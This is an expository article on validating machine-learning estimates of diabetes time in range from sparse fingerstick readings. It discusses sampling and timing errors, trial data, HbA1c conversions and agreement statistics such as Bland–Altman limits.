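# Validating machine-learning estimates of clinical metrics when the reference device is costly or unavailable

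## Continuous metrics, reference devices and their substitutes

Some medical quantities describe a period of time. Time in range, a measure of diabetes control, is the share of time that a patient's blood sugar (glucose) stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). Measuring it directly requires a device that records glucose day and night, which many patients don't have, so researchers have built machine-learning models that estimate it from a few cheap measurements. They validate these models by comparing the estimates with readings from a reference device, the instrument whose readings count as the standard. This is straightforward when every patient has worn the device, but much harder when few or none have. Blood pressure raises a similar problem because watches and rings now estimate what an inflatable arm cuff measures.

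A patient with type 1 diabetes who measures her glucose by finger prick five times a day has 70 readings after two weeks. A sensor on her arm would have recorded 4,032. Her doctor wants to know her time in range, the share of time her glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, because guidelines set a target for it. The doctor can calculate the share of finger-prick readings in that range, but the patient chose when to take them, so this share can differ substantially from the share of time.

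### What the three measurements capture

A fingerstick reading gives the glucose level in one drop of blood at one moment. The patient puts the drop on a disposable test strip, which a small meter reads. Clinicians call a series of these readings self-monitoring of blood glucose (SMBG).

A continuous glucose monitor (CGM) is a sensor worn on the skin for days at a time. It measures glucose in the interstitial fluid, the fluid between the cells, about every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Its readings have errors, but it is the reference for time in range because that metric is a count of CGM readings.

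HbA1c, which doctors have relied on for decades, is a laboratory blood value, a percentage that rises with the average glucose of the past two to three months. Shah, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Association of HbA1c and an updated glucose management indicator (uGMI)* that it can be distorted by how fast the body replaces red blood cells, inherited variants of hemoglobin, and differences between people. Even an undistorted HbA1c reflects only average glucose and does not show the swings. According to *Type 1 diabetes, ageing and frailty*, a 2026 review, patients with a high HbA1c can still be at risk of low glucose, including lows they do not feel.

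A crude pair of invented patients makes the point. One has a glucose of exactly 150 mg/dL all day and all night. The other spends half the time at 60 and half at 240, which also averages 150. Shah and colleagues give a formula for the HbA1c to expect from an average sensor glucose $\bar{g}$ in mg/dL:

$$\text{HbA1c (\%)} = \frac{1}{15.36/\bar{g} + 0.0425}$$

For both patients it yields 6.9%. The steady patient's time in range is 100%, and the other's is zero.

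### Time in range as a formula

Let $g_{d,t}$ be the CGM reading on day $d$ in the five-minute slot $t$. Lei, Lobo and Xie (2025), in *DPA-Net*, a neural network that estimates time in range from fingersticks, use the standard two-week window, so $d$ runs from 1 to 14 and $t$ from 1 to 288. The three shares are then

$$\text{Time in range} = \frac{1}{4032}\sum_{d=1}^{14}\sum_{t=1}^{288}\mathbf{1}(70 \le g_{d,t} \le 180)$$

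$$\text{Time above range} = \frac{1}{4032}\sum_{d=1}^{14}\sum_{t=1}^{288}\mathbf{1}(g_{d,t} > 180)$$

$$\text{Time below range} = \frac{1}{4032}\sum_{d=1}^{14}\sum_{t=1}^{288}\mathbf{1}(g_{d,t} < 70)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so each sum is a count. Multiplying by 100 turns the shares into percentages. One percentage point is about 40 readings, or a little over 14 minutes a day.

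Every reading falls into exactly one of the three groups, so the shares sum to 100%. If a model underestimates time in range by six percentage points, it must overestimate the other two shares by a combined six points. The formulas also ignore order. A single three-hour low adds 36 readings to time below range, and so do 36 separate five-minute lows. A model can therefore get the metric right even if it gets the timing of highs and lows wrong.

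The American Diabetes Association's 2026 Standards of Care recommend a time in range above 70% and an HbA1c below 7% for most adults, according to Medical Dialogues' *ADA 2026 Guidelines Recommend Earlier Use of Diabetes Technology and Personalized Care*. *Real-World Clinical Impact of Using Personal Glucose Targets*, a study of insulin pumps controlled partly by CGM readings, uses the companion limit for low glucose, which is a time below range under 4%, or about 58 minutes a day.

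Avoiding low glucose takes higher priority in older people, because many of them no longer feel a low coming on and a severe one can do more harm than weeks of moderately high glucose. The international consensus therefore accepts a time in range of only 50% for older and high-risk patients but limits time below range to under 1%, or about 15 minutes a day, according to the *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices*. A 2026 clinical guideline cited in *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* gives the same two figures for frail patients. An error of three percentage points would matter little in a time in range of 50%, but it is three times the entire allowance for time below range.

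### Estimating the past and forecasting the future

The doctor wants to know what share of a past two-week period the patient's glucose spent in range. That share has a definite value, which the model has to estimate from the 70 readings she took. Forecasting is a different task, such as predicting what her glucose will be in half an hour or whether she will have a low tonight.

Much of the earlier machine-learning work on fingersticks was forecasting. Lei and colleagues review models that predict low-glucose events in type 2 diabetes (Sudharsan and colleagues), lows after meals (Oviedo and colleagues), and near-future glucose levels (Faruqui and colleagues). Lei and colleagues knew of no earlier model that estimated time in range from fingersticks.

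A glucose forecast is hard to get right because it depends on meals, exercise and insulin doses that have not happened yet, but the patient can easily check it with a finger-prick test half an hour later. An HbA1c estimate, such as one from the model by Li and colleagues, is nearly as easy to check, because an ordinary laboratory test measures HbA1c. No later blood test can measure time in range over the past two weeks, so an estimate of it can be checked only if the patient wore a sensor during those weeks. A model's good forecasting record is not a substitute for that comparison.

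### Why the reference is often missing

*Moving Forward on Access to Glucose Self-Monitoring Technologies* (Vetter, 2026) reports that 81% of the 589 million people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries. It also reports that no government in those countries buys continuous glucose monitors (CGMs) except that of Brasília, Brazil, which provides them to people with type 1 diabetes. A US International Trade Commission briefing cites research that found CGM availability in lower-middle-income countries "almost nonexistent".

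Patients there who want a sensor mostly buy it online with their own money. Some order from abroad, pay heavily for shipping, and then find that the manufacturer has blocked the product from working in their country. Patients who prick their fingers can save money by testing three times a day instead of five, but a sensor costs the same however often its wearer checks it.

Test strips are only relatively cheap. Vetter notes that self-monitoring tools can cost a patient more than insulin. In *Price components of blood glucose meters and test strips* (2024), Health Action International calls retail prices in these countries potentially "exorbitant". Beran, Ewen and colleagues surveyed clinics and pharmacies in Fiji, Indonesia, Kyrgyzstan, Mali, Peru and Vietnam for *Availability, prices and affordability of self-monitoring blood glucose devices* (2025). Vetter, who took part in the survey,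 describes the gap between market prices and what patients can pay as massive. A separate Indonesian study, *Availability, price and affordability of insulin*, based its costs on five tests a day, the same number as the patient above. At that rate, a patient uses 150 strips a month, often at their own expense.

The daily burden of finger pricks is an obstacle to blood glucose testing, in addition to cost. Caregivers of children with type 1 diabetes in Kyrgyzstan, Mali, Tanzania and Peru described this burden in *Caregiver Perceptions of Blood Glucose Monitoring in Children and Adolescents*. Anyone building a model for such settings should expect patients to test less often than their doctors advise and to run out of strips before the end of the month.

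Sensors may become cheaper, since new manufacturers have entered the market and Vetter reports that the estimated cost of making a CGM at scale is well below what buyers in poorer countries pay. But current policy does not depend on cheaper sensors. In its first guidelines on type 1 diabetes in adults, WHO (2026) accepts either fingersticks or a CGM for testing at home, and suggests urine tests where no blood test is available. Its target for 2030 is affordable insulin and blood glucose self-monitoring for everyone with type 1 diabetes, which a country can meet with meters and strips alone. Fingersticks will probably remain the only record for many patients well after 2030.

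The reference device can be unavailable in rich countries too. Lei and colleagues note that some teenagers and young adults cannot afford a sensor, find it uncomfortable or stop wearing it.

### Three situations

How much anyone can learn about a model's accuracy depends on where the reference is missing.

Some patients may have paired data, meaning that they wore a CGM and pricked their fingers over the same two weeks. Lei, Repaske and Xie (2026) needed both kinds of data to train PACD-Net, a successor to DPA-Net. Researchers can also use paired data to test a model directly. They set some patients aside, give the model only those patients' fingersticks, and subtract the CGM's time in range from the model's estimate to get each patient's error in percentage points. The errors apply to patients like those in the test, but the test doesn't establish how well they apply to anyone else.

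Sometimes no paired data exist for the patients the model is meant to serve. For example, a clinic may have meters and strips but no patients who have ever worn a sensor. Its staff can use a model built on patients elsewhere to estimate every patient's time in range, but unless they can borrow some sensors, they cannot tell from the clinic's own records whether the estimates are right. Lei and colleagues write in both papers that such models could help most in low- and middle-income countries, so the clinics that most need the estimates are often the least able to check them.

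Sometimes the reference device did not exist when the data were collected. In the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial (DCCT), which ended in 1993, intensive insulin treatment cut the risk of developing retinopathy, a disease of the retina, by 76% compared with conventional treatment among people who had none at the start. The trial made HbA1c the standard measure of diabetes control. Its participants also took fingersticks at seven points in the day, but no continuous glucose monitor (CGM) was on the market yet.

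Researchers have since reanalyzed those fingersticks. Some computed CGM-style metrics directly from the seven points, and others first converted the points into virtual CGM traces. Shah and colleagues report that this work found strong links between the resulting metrics and diabetes complications. Scientists and regulators hesitate to accept CGM metrics as trial outcomes because the evidence behind HbA1c is so much stronger. A trustworthy reconstruction would let researchers use the same trial as evidence for time in range.

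However, those links are weak evidence that the reconstructed values are accurate. Shah and colleagues' own study used real CGM data from adults with type 1 diabetes, 71 of whom developed retinopathy. They scored how well each metric separated those patients from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Average glucose scored 0.733 and time in range 0.682, so a reconstruction that recovered each DCCT participant's average glucose but got time in range wrong could still show a strong link with eye disease.

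## Why a few readings misstate a continuous metric

The simplest way to estimate time in range from fingersticks is to calculate the share of readings that are in range. If 49 of a patient's 70 readings over two weeks are in range, the estimate is 70%. Seventy readings are a small sample of two weeks, so the estimate can be too high or too low by chance (chance error). Patients also choose when to test, so the readings may come from hours that are better or worse than the rest of the day (timing error). Collecting more readings reduces chance error but not timing error.

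### Chance error

Suppose a patient tests at $n$ moments picked at random from the two weeks, and her true share is $p$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between her estimate and the truth, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a true time in range of 70% and 70 readings, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points, so about 95% of estimates will fall between 59% and 81%. A patient whose control has not changed could easily show 64% in one fortnight and 76% in the next, on opposite sides of the 70% target. Halving the error takes four times as many readings, or 20 finger pricks a day.

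The standard error for time below range is smaller in percentage points but much larger relative to the true value. If the true value is 3%, the standard error is 2.0 points. The patient can expect about two low readings in the fortnight and has a 12% chance ($0.97^{70}$) of recording none.

The measured percentage also moves in coarse steps. One low reading out of 70 gives 1.4%, two give 2.9% and three give 4.3%, so under the usual 4% limit a patient with two lows passes and a patient with three fails. A patient whose true value is 3% has a 35% chance of recording three or more lows and appearing to exceed the limit, while one whose true value is 6% has a 20% chance of recording two or fewer and appearing to be within it. The 1% limit for older and high-risk patients can't be checked this way, because a single low reading already exceeds it. A patient whose true value is 2% still has a 24%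 chance of recording no lows.

### When readings come close together

These calculations assume that the readings are independent, as they would be if the patient tested at random moments. Real tests often come in clusters. If a patient gets a low glucose reading, eats something and tests again 15 minutes later, the second reading adds little new information because glucose changes slowly.

Camerlingo, Vettoretti and colleagues (2020), in *An analytical approach to determine the optimal duration of continuous glucose monitoring*, measured how quickly the correlation between glucose readings fades as the time between them grows. They took sensor traces from 148 adults with type 1 diabetes and replaced each reading with a 1 if it was below 70 mg/dL and a 0 otherwise. The correlation between two of these values was multiplied by a roughly constant factor, $\alpha$, for every five minutes between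 them. The median $\alpha$ was 0.867, which gives a correlation of 0.65 after 15 minutes, 0.18 after an hour and less than 0.01 after three hours.

If reading $i$ falls in five-minute slot $k_i$, their model gives a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha^{|k_i-k_j|}}$$

When the readings are many hours apart, the double sum is close to $n$ and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Suppose instead that the 70 readings form 35 pairs, with the two readings in each pair taken 15 minutes apart. For a true time below range of 3%, the standard error rises from 2.0 to 2.6 points and the chance of recording no low doubles to 24%. The 70 readings then carry about as much information as 42 independent ones.

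Five tests spread across the day are hours apart, so the simple formula is nearly right for lows. It is inaccurate for patients who test in bursts, and a doctor looking only at the total number of readings would not notice the error.

### Timing error

Let $h_t$ be 1 if glucose is low in slot $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $w_t$ be the chance that the patient tests in that slot. As the readings accumulate, the share of them that are low approaches

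$$\frac{\sum_t w_t h_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

If $w_t$ is the same in every slot, this equals time below range. Otherwise, the hours in which the patient tests more often count for more. Two hypothetical patients show how much this uneven weighting can raise or lower the result.

The first patient's glucose is low for 8% of her six-hour night and 2% of the other 18 hours. That is about 29 minutes at night and 22 minutes during the day, or 3.5% of the full 24 hours. She tests only while awake, so about 2% of her fingersticks are low. After a year she has 1,825 readings and a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, but her estimate is still near 2%, about 1.5 points below the true value.

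The second patient is also low 3.5% of the time, with no difference between day and night. Lows make him shaky, and he reaches for his meter three times as often when he is low as when he is not. If $r$ is that ratio, the share of low readings approaches

$$\frac{rp}{rp + (1-p)} = \frac{3 \times 0.035}{3 \times 0.035 + 0.965} \approx 0.098$$

His fingersticks show a time below range of about 10%, nearly three times the true value. A doctor who relied on the two records would probably reduce his insulin and leave hers unchanged, although both patients spend the same amount of time below range.

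The two errors can also cancel. If the first patient tested 1.8 times as often during her daytime lows, her fingersticks would happen to give the correct figure, 3.5%. That estimate would become wrong as soon as her nighttime glucose or her testing habits changed.

Both habits are common. Lei and colleagues report that patients test around meals and when they feel symptoms of low glucose, and rarely between midnight and 5 a.m. In *Nocturnal Hypoglycaemia in Patients with Diabetes Mellitus*, Jermendy, Kecskes and Nagy (2021) analyzed Hungarian records of 9.86 million fingersticks that 8,190 patients had uploaded over a decade. Only 9% fell between midnight and 6 a.m., which is a quarter of the day. If the first patient tested in that pattern, her fingersticks would show a time below range of 2.6%, still well short of 3.5%.

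Calculating the night and day shares separately and weighting them by the hours they represent would remove the error from her testing pattern, provided that she tests at random moments within each period, but it would increase chance error. At the Hungarian rate, only six or seven of her 70 readings would come from the night, and they would represent a quarter of her time. Her standard error would therefore rise from 1.9 points to 3.0. To avoid that increase, she would have to wake up and test more often.

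The missing hours matter because lows at night are common and easily missed. *A Patient- and Function-Centric Model/Approach for Hypoglycemia Management in Older Adults*, a review, cites a study by Ruan and colleagues of 17,658 people with diabetes, in which the largest number of lows occurred between 1 and 5 a.m. *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, a review focused on children and adolescents, cites sensor research in which the time spent low at night averaged 81 minutes. Almost half of these lows went unnoticed by both the patients and their families. A sensor records 16 readings during a low of that length, while fingersticks usually record none.

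Even when a patient records a low at night, a single fingerstick doesn't show how long it lasted. In the Hungarian data, 82% of night readings below 54 mg/dL had no second reading within two hours, so a ten-minute low and a four-hour low both count as one reading.

Whether a few readings overstate or understate time in range depends on when the patient tests. A patient who tests mainly before meals will tend to miss the peaks that follow, so her glucose will look better controlled than it is, whereas testing mainly after meals will make it look worse.

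### The REPLACE-BG trial

REPLACE-BG, a randomized trial at 14 American diabetes practices, produced the paired data needed to measure these errors. The trial tested whether patients could safely dose insulin from CGM readings without confirming them by fingerstick. It randomized 226 adults between May 2015 and March 2016 and followed them for 26 weeks.

All the participants had had type 1 diabetes for at least a year, used an insulin pump, and had an HbA1c of 9.0% or lower. On average, they were 44 years old, had had diabetes for 24 years, and had an HbA1c of 7.0%. About 92% were non-Hispanic white, and roughly half of those who disclosed their household income reported at least $100,000 a year. The investigators excluded people who had recently had severe low blood sugar, who had largely lost the ability to feel low blood sugar, or whose glucose was below 60 mg/dL more than 10% of the time.

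They also selected for patients who tested diligently. Before randomization, every candidate went through a run-in of two to ten weeks, during which most had to average at least four fingersticks a day on 90% of days. Of the 276 people who started the run-in, 50 never entered the trial, 24 of them because they did not test often enough. The clinics that most need an estimate from fingersticks have many patients who, like those 24, test too rarely to meet such a requirement.

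Everyone wore a Dexcom G4 Platinum, a sensor that its wearer calibrates with fingersticks, normally two a day. The instructions for other fingersticks differed between the groups:

- The 77 people in the comparison group tested whenever they took a dose of insulin for food or high glucose, whenever they treated or tried to prevent a low, and at bedtime. They averaged 5.4 tests a day.
- The 149 people in the CGM-only group averaged 2.8 tests a day, including the calibrations. Beyond those, they tested only in listed circumstances, such as illness, the first 12 hours of a new sensor, symptoms of a low that the sensor did not show, a low that had not begun to rise 20 minutes after treatment, or a sensor reading above 250 mg/dL before an insulin dose.

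Time in range averaged 63% in the CGM-only group and 65% in the comparison group. Both averages were unchanged from the start of the trial, and the adjusted difference between the groups was zero.

The instructions complicate any use of the data to study fingersticks. Under several of them, participants were to test when their glucose was abnormal, as the second invented patient does. Participants could also see their sensor readings, so they often had a good idea of what a fingerstick would show before they took it. Patients without a sensor choose their testing times differently. The closest match to their situation was the first part of the run-in, when participants who were not regular CGM users wore a sensor for 14 days with its display hidden and averaged at least three fingersticks a day.

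### Fingersticks against the sensor

In 2020, Avari and colleagues used the REPLACE-BG data to compare the shares of time in each glucose range calculated from fingersticks with those from the sensor. Lei and colleagues, summarizing the published findings in adults with well-controlled type 1 diabetes, report that fingersticks understate time in range and overstate both time above range and time below range. The pattern appears over two weeks, a month and a year, and is stronger over shorter periods.

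Chance raises some patients' estimates and lowers others', so it cannot produce a difference that runs in one direction and persists over a year of readings. This suggests that the cause is when patients take readings, and the direction is what we would expect if people test when something seems wrong. Chance explains why individual discrepancies grow in short windows, but not why the average difference would also grow.

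Lei and colleagues calculated the size of this error for two-week records from the same trial, as a baseline for their neural network. They compared the share of fingersticks in each range with the sensor's share. The average absolute error was 9.7 percentage points for time in range, 9.3 for time above range and 2.2 for time below range.

For a patient with the trial's typical time in range of 63%, chance alone would give an average error of about 4.6 points with five readings a day and about 6 points with three. The observed average error of 9.7 points is well above both. Timing probably explains much of the rest, along with disagreement between the meter and the sensor. For time below range, chance could account for most of the observed average error of 2.2 points. At a true value of 3%, chance alone would give an average error of about 1.6 points with five readings a day and about 2.1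 with three.

An error of 9.7 points is large compared with the differences between these patients, whose time in range had a standard deviation of 13 points across the trial. Ignoring the fingersticks and assigning every participant the group average would have produced an average error of roughly 10 points.

### Estimates from HbA1c and clinic blood tests

Many patients without a sensor have an HbA1c result, which reflects glucose at all hours, including overnight. In *The Relationship of Hemoglobin A1C to Time-in-Range in Patients with Diabetes*, Vigersky and McMahon (2019) pooled paired values from 18 articles and found a correlation of −0.84 between the two measures. Time in range that was 10 percentage points higher corresponded to HbA1c that was 0.8 percentage points lower. Clinicians have used this relationship to estimate time in range when they had no CGM data.

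The relationship is looser among individual patients. *The relationships between time in range, hyperglycemia metrics, and HbA1c* (2019) used data from four trials of 545 adults with type 1 diabetes. On average, a time in range of 70% corresponded to an HbA1c of about 7%, and 50% to about 8%, but people with the same time in range had widely different HbA1c values. In this study, a difference of ten percentage points in time in range corresponded to a difference of only 0.6 percentage points in HbA1c.

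In the largest test, *Associations Between HbA1c and Glucose Time in Range Using Continuous Glucose Monitoring*, Eliasson, Allansson Kjölhede and colleagues (2024) compared the two measures in 27,980 adults with type 1 diabetes from Sweden's national diabetes register. The correlation was −0.71, so HbA1c accounted for about half the variation in time in range. Since time in range had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points in this group, even the best straight-line conversion from HbA1c would leave a typical error of about 13 points. HbA1c accounted for only 8% of the variation in time below range, so a doctor using it to estimate a patient's lows would do barely better than one who assumed the national average.

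Using such results backwards can also mislead. In the Swedish data, a ten-point rise in time in range went with a fall of about 0.44 points in HbA1c. Inverting that ratio suggests that a one-point fall in HbA1c goes with a rise of about 23 points in time in range. The line that best predicts time in range from HbA1c, calculated from the correlation and the two standard deviations, gives a rise of only about 11.5 points. The inverted figure is too large because a fitted line pulls its predictions toward the average of the metric it predicts.

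Repeating an HbA1c test will not remove its error as an estimate of time in range. Sterner Isaksson, Imberg and colleagues (2024), in *Discordance between mean glucose and time in range in relation to HbA1c*, followed adults with type 1 diabetes through two linked Swedish trials lasting two and a half years. At a given time in range, one person in ten had an HbA1c more than 0.8 percentage points from the general trend. By Vigersky and McMahon's conversion, 0.8 points of HbA1c corresponds to ten percentage points of time in range. Time in range accounted for 60% of the variation in HbA1c when the model fitted one line to everyone, and 86% when it allowed for each person's own deviation. These deviations persisted, so a patient whose HbA1c is misleading this year will probably have the same problem next year.

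Sterner Isaksson and colleagues found that, among people with the same time in range, those with more time below range had a lower HbA1c. Estimates of time in range converted from HbA1c will therefore tend to be too high for patients with many lows, who may most need a change in treatment.

In a 2023 study of 399 people with type 2 diabetes at Nanjing First Hospital, researchers combined HbA1c with two other blood tests, glucose after an overnight fast and glucose two hours after a sugar drink or a test meal. They fed all three values to a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 400. Each tree splits patients into groups by a series of thresholds, so the forest can capture relationships that are not straight lines. The researchers trained it on 80% of the patients, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated the random split 20 times.

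The random forest's average error was 14.8 percentage points, against 16.7 for a linear model with the same three inputs and 21.3 for the published conversion from HbA1c alone. The researchers fitted the first two models to Nanjing patients but took the conversion from Vigersky and McMahon, so part of the improvement over the conversion may not come from the extra tests. In linear models fitted to their own data, HbA1c alone explained 26% of the variation in time in range and the three tests together explained 36%, a fairly modest gain.

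The Nanjing errors are not directly comparable with the 9.7 points from fingersticks in REPLACE-BG. The Nanjing patients had a different type of diabetes and much higher glucose, with an average HbA1c of 8.9%, and each "true" time in range came from only about three days of sensor data. Still, an average error of nearly 15 points is too large to distinguish a patient with 60% time in range from one with 70%. The two added tests covered a single morning in the clinic, and the model had no readings from the patient's ordinary days or nights.

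## Bias, agreement and the figures used to report error

A validation study needs several error figures because methods that err in different ways can have the same average error. Raw fingersticks in REPLACE-BG, for example, had an average error of 9.7 percentage points. A method could produce that figure by being 9.7 points too low for every patient, or by being exact for half of them and about 19 points wrong for the rest. Adding 9.7 points to every estimate would completely correct the first method but would not help the second.

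In a hypothetical large group of patients, true time in range averages 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A model's estimate is exactly 8 points too low for every patient, so a patient at 70% gets an estimate of 62%. In the formulas below, $y_i$ is the reference value for patient $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the estimate, $e_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i$ is the error, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the errors. A bar marks an average over all $n$ patients.

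| Measure | Formula | Question | Invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | $\bar{e} = \frac{1}{n}\sum e_i$ | Are the estimates too high or too low on average? | −8 points |
| MAE | $\frac{1}{n}\sum \lvert e_i \rvert$ | How large is the average error, ignoring direction? | 8 points |
| RMSE | $\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum e_i^2}$ | How large is a typical error if big ones count for more? | 8 points |
| Correlation, $r$ | $\frac{\sum (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (\hat{y}_i - \bar{\hat{y}})^2 \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$ | How closely do the pairs follow a straight line, whichever line it is? | 1 |
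| R² | $1 - \frac{\sum e_i^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$ | How much smaller is the squared error than if every patient got the group average? | 0.72 |
| Limits of agreement | $\bar{e} \pm 1.96\,s$ | Between what values do about 95% of the errors lie? | −8 to −8 points |

The mean squared error is 8², or 64, and the variance of the true values is 15², or 225, so R² is 1 − 64/225 = 0.72. Some researchers instead use R² to mean the squared correlation, which here is a perfect 1 despite the 8-point error. *Quantitative Structure–Reactivity Relationships for Synthesis Planning*, a chemistry paper, notes that the symbol has no universal convention and recommends that researchers always specify which quantity they mean. A mix-up of this kind may explain why Lei and colleagues list a higher R² for raw fingersticks (0.86) than for DPA-Net (0.69), although the fingersticks' errors were about twice as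 large.

RMSE combines two kinds of error:

$$\text{RMSE}^2 = \text{bias}^2 + s^2$$

In the invented model, the entire mean squared error of 64 comes from bias. Another model, with errors that scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 8 points, would have the same RMSE and R². Its limits of agreement would run from about −16 to +16 points, and adding a constant to the estimates would not narrow them.

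R² also depends on how much the patients differ from one another. An RMSE of 8 points gives an R² of 0.62 in a group like REPLACE-BG, where the standard deviation of time in range was 13 points, and 0.82 in a group like the Swedish register, where the standard deviation was 19 points. In a group with a standard deviation below 8 points, R² would be negative, because using the group average for every patient would give a smaller RMSE than the model.

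Statisticians disagree about whether this dependence is a fault. Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE*, prefer R² to MAE and RMSE. There is a good case for a relative measure, because the same error in points matters far more for time below range than for time in range. But doctors read estimates in percentage points, and converting R² into points requires the metric's standard deviation among the patients studied. The case for squared correlation is weaker. *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data* cites repeated advice against using it to measure accuracy, and notes that it is still one of the most widely used measures in many fields.

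### Correlation and agreement

Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, objected that researchers comparing a new instrument with an old one often reported the correlation between them as if it showed agreement. Correlation is perfect whenever the points lie on a straight line, but the instruments agree only if the points lie on the line where both readings are equal. For example, a model that estimated every patient's time in range at half the reference value would have a correlation of 1 with the reference.

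Seventeen of the researchers' colleagues and relatives blew into two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out. The correlation between the meters' readings was 0.94 overall, 0.88 among people with readings below 500 liters per minute and 0.90 among those above. It was higher overall only because the whole group covered a wider range, not because the meters agreed better.

Bland and Altman then subtracted one meter's reading from the other's. The average difference was a negligible −2.1 liters per minute, but the standard deviation was 38.8. The limits of agreement therefore ran from about −80 to +76, too wide for clinical use in people whose readings mostly lay between 250 and 650. They contrasted this with two ways of measuring oxygen saturation, where the limits were −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points and the new method could safely replace the old.

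Their method became standard. A 2012 review, *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, found it in 85% of the agreement studies examined.

### How to read a Bland–Altman plot

The plot has one dot per patient. The horizontal position is the average of the estimate and the reference, and the vertical position is the difference between them. A horizontal line marks the bias, and the lines above and below it mark the limits of agreement. For the invented model, every dot lies on a horizontal line at −8. For the model with scattered errors, the dots form a band around zero, mostly between −16 and +16.

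The limits assume that the band is level and equally wide throughout, so a reader should first check both. If the band tilts, the bias varies with the size of the measurement. If it fans out, a single pair of limits will be too wide at one end and too narrow at the other. Bland and Altman suggest taking logarithms when the errors grow in proportion to the measurement, which turns the limits into percentages of the reading. Errors in time below range will often fan out, because a value near zero can be overestimated by more than it can be underestimated. But some patients have no lows, and zero has no logarithm, so separate limits for patients with few and many lows are more practical.

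The limits of agreement are also estimates, each with a standard error of about $\sqrt{3s^2/n}$, compared with $\sqrt{s^2/n}$ for the bias. Bland and Altman's lower limit, based on only 17 people, had a 95% confidence interval of −114 to −45. If the model with scattered errors were tested on 100 patients, each of its limits would be uncertain by about 2.7 points in either direction.

### Several fortnights from one patient

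These formulas assume that each patient contributes one error. But a patient who wears a sensor for 26 weeks supplies 13 two-week windows, and a trial with 226 such patients could supply 2,938 windows. Those windows aren't independent, because a patient who never tests at night, for example, will probably get an estimate that is wrong in the same direction in every window.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 8 points and half of their variance comes from differences between patients that persist from one window to the next. An analyst who treated all 2,938 errors as independent would report a standard error of 0.15 points for the bias. The correct figure is 0.39, because the errors are equivalent to only about 420 independent ones. Extending the trial for years would barely reduce it, because the standard error can't fall below 0.38 without more patients.

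Analysts can avoid the mistake by resampling patients, a form of the bootstrap. They draw 226 patients at random, allowing the same patient to be drawn more than once, and include all of a patient's windows each time that patient is drawn. They then recalculate the bias and the limits, and repeat this about 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the values for each figure is its 95% confidence interval. Drawing individual windows instead would make the interval too narrow again.

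Averaging each patient's 13 errors first causes a different problem. It removes much of the variation between windows, so the limits shrink from about ±16 to ±12 points, although a doctor will see an estimate from one fortnight and not from 13. Bland and Altman give a correction for the case of two measurements by each method:

$$s_c = \sqrt{s_D^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}s_1^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}s_2^2}$$

Here $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences between the two methods' averages, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the differences between each method's repeats. For the breathing meters, averaging reduced the standard deviation to 33.2, and the correction raised it to 37.7, close to the 38.8 from single readings.

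Researchers also need repeat measurements to tell whether two methods disagree or one of them merely gives inconsistent readings, as *A scoping review of statistical methods* points out. Successive fortnights are poor repeats because the patient's true time in range changes too. A better test is to draw several sets of simulated fingersticks from the same sensor trace and see how much the model's estimates differ.

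Researchers also have to keep each patient's data together, in either the training set or the test set. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, showed how much this matters with smartphone recordings of 30 people who were sitting, standing, lying down, walking or climbing stairs. They trained a random forest to recognize the activity. When they tested it on people who were not in the training set, it misclassified between 7% and 27% of the recordings, depending on how many people it had been trained on. When they split the recordings at random, so that the same people appeared in both sets, the error was about 2% even with only two people. In a simulation where they could calculate the true error, splitting by person gave an estimate much closer to it. They also reviewed published studies that predicted clinical outcomes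 from phones or wearable sensors, and almost half had used the random split.

If one of a patient's fortnights is in the training data and another is in the validation data, a flexible glucose model may likewise identify her by her testing times and return a value close to her time in range in the training data. Lei and colleagues state that no patient appears in both sets for PACD-Net. Splitting by patient corrects the reported error but doesn't improve the model, which may still have learned patterns specific to its training patients. Little therefore cautions in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* that the split leaves an important problem unsolved.

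### Why estimates shrink toward the average

A model may receive identical fingerstick data for two patients, one with a true time in range of 64% and the other 76%. It must then give both the same estimate. If it minimizes squared error, that estimate will be 70%, the average of the two.

The general argument takes three steps. Let $x$ stand for everything the model receives about a patient. For any estimate $c$, the expected squared error among patients with the same $x$ is

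$$E[(y-c)^2 \mid x] = \text{Var}(y \mid x) + (E[y \mid x] - c)^2$$

The model can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when $c$ equals $E[y \mid x]$, the average true value among those patients. An ideal model therefore returns this conditional average, $m(x)$. The variance of the true values then splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(y) = \text{Var}(m(x)) + E[\text{Var}(y \mid x)]$$

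Unless $x$ determines $y$ exactly, the second part is positive, so the estimates vary less than the truth. For an ideal model, R² is the ratio of $\text{Var}(m(x))$ to $\text{Var}(y)$. The covariance between estimate and truth also equals $\text{Var}(m(x))$, so a straight line fitted to the estimates as a function of the truth has a slope of R². If the relationship is linear, a patient whose true value is $y$ has an expected estimate of

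$$\mu + R^2(y - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the population average. With an R² of 0.69 and an average of 65%, a patient truly at 45% has an expected estimate of 65 − 0.69 × 20, or about 51%. A patient truly at 85% has an expected estimate of about 79%. The errors of +6 and −6 points cancel, and the overall bias is zero while the patients with the worst control look better than they are. If the true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points, 16% of patients are below 50%, but only 11% of the estimates are.

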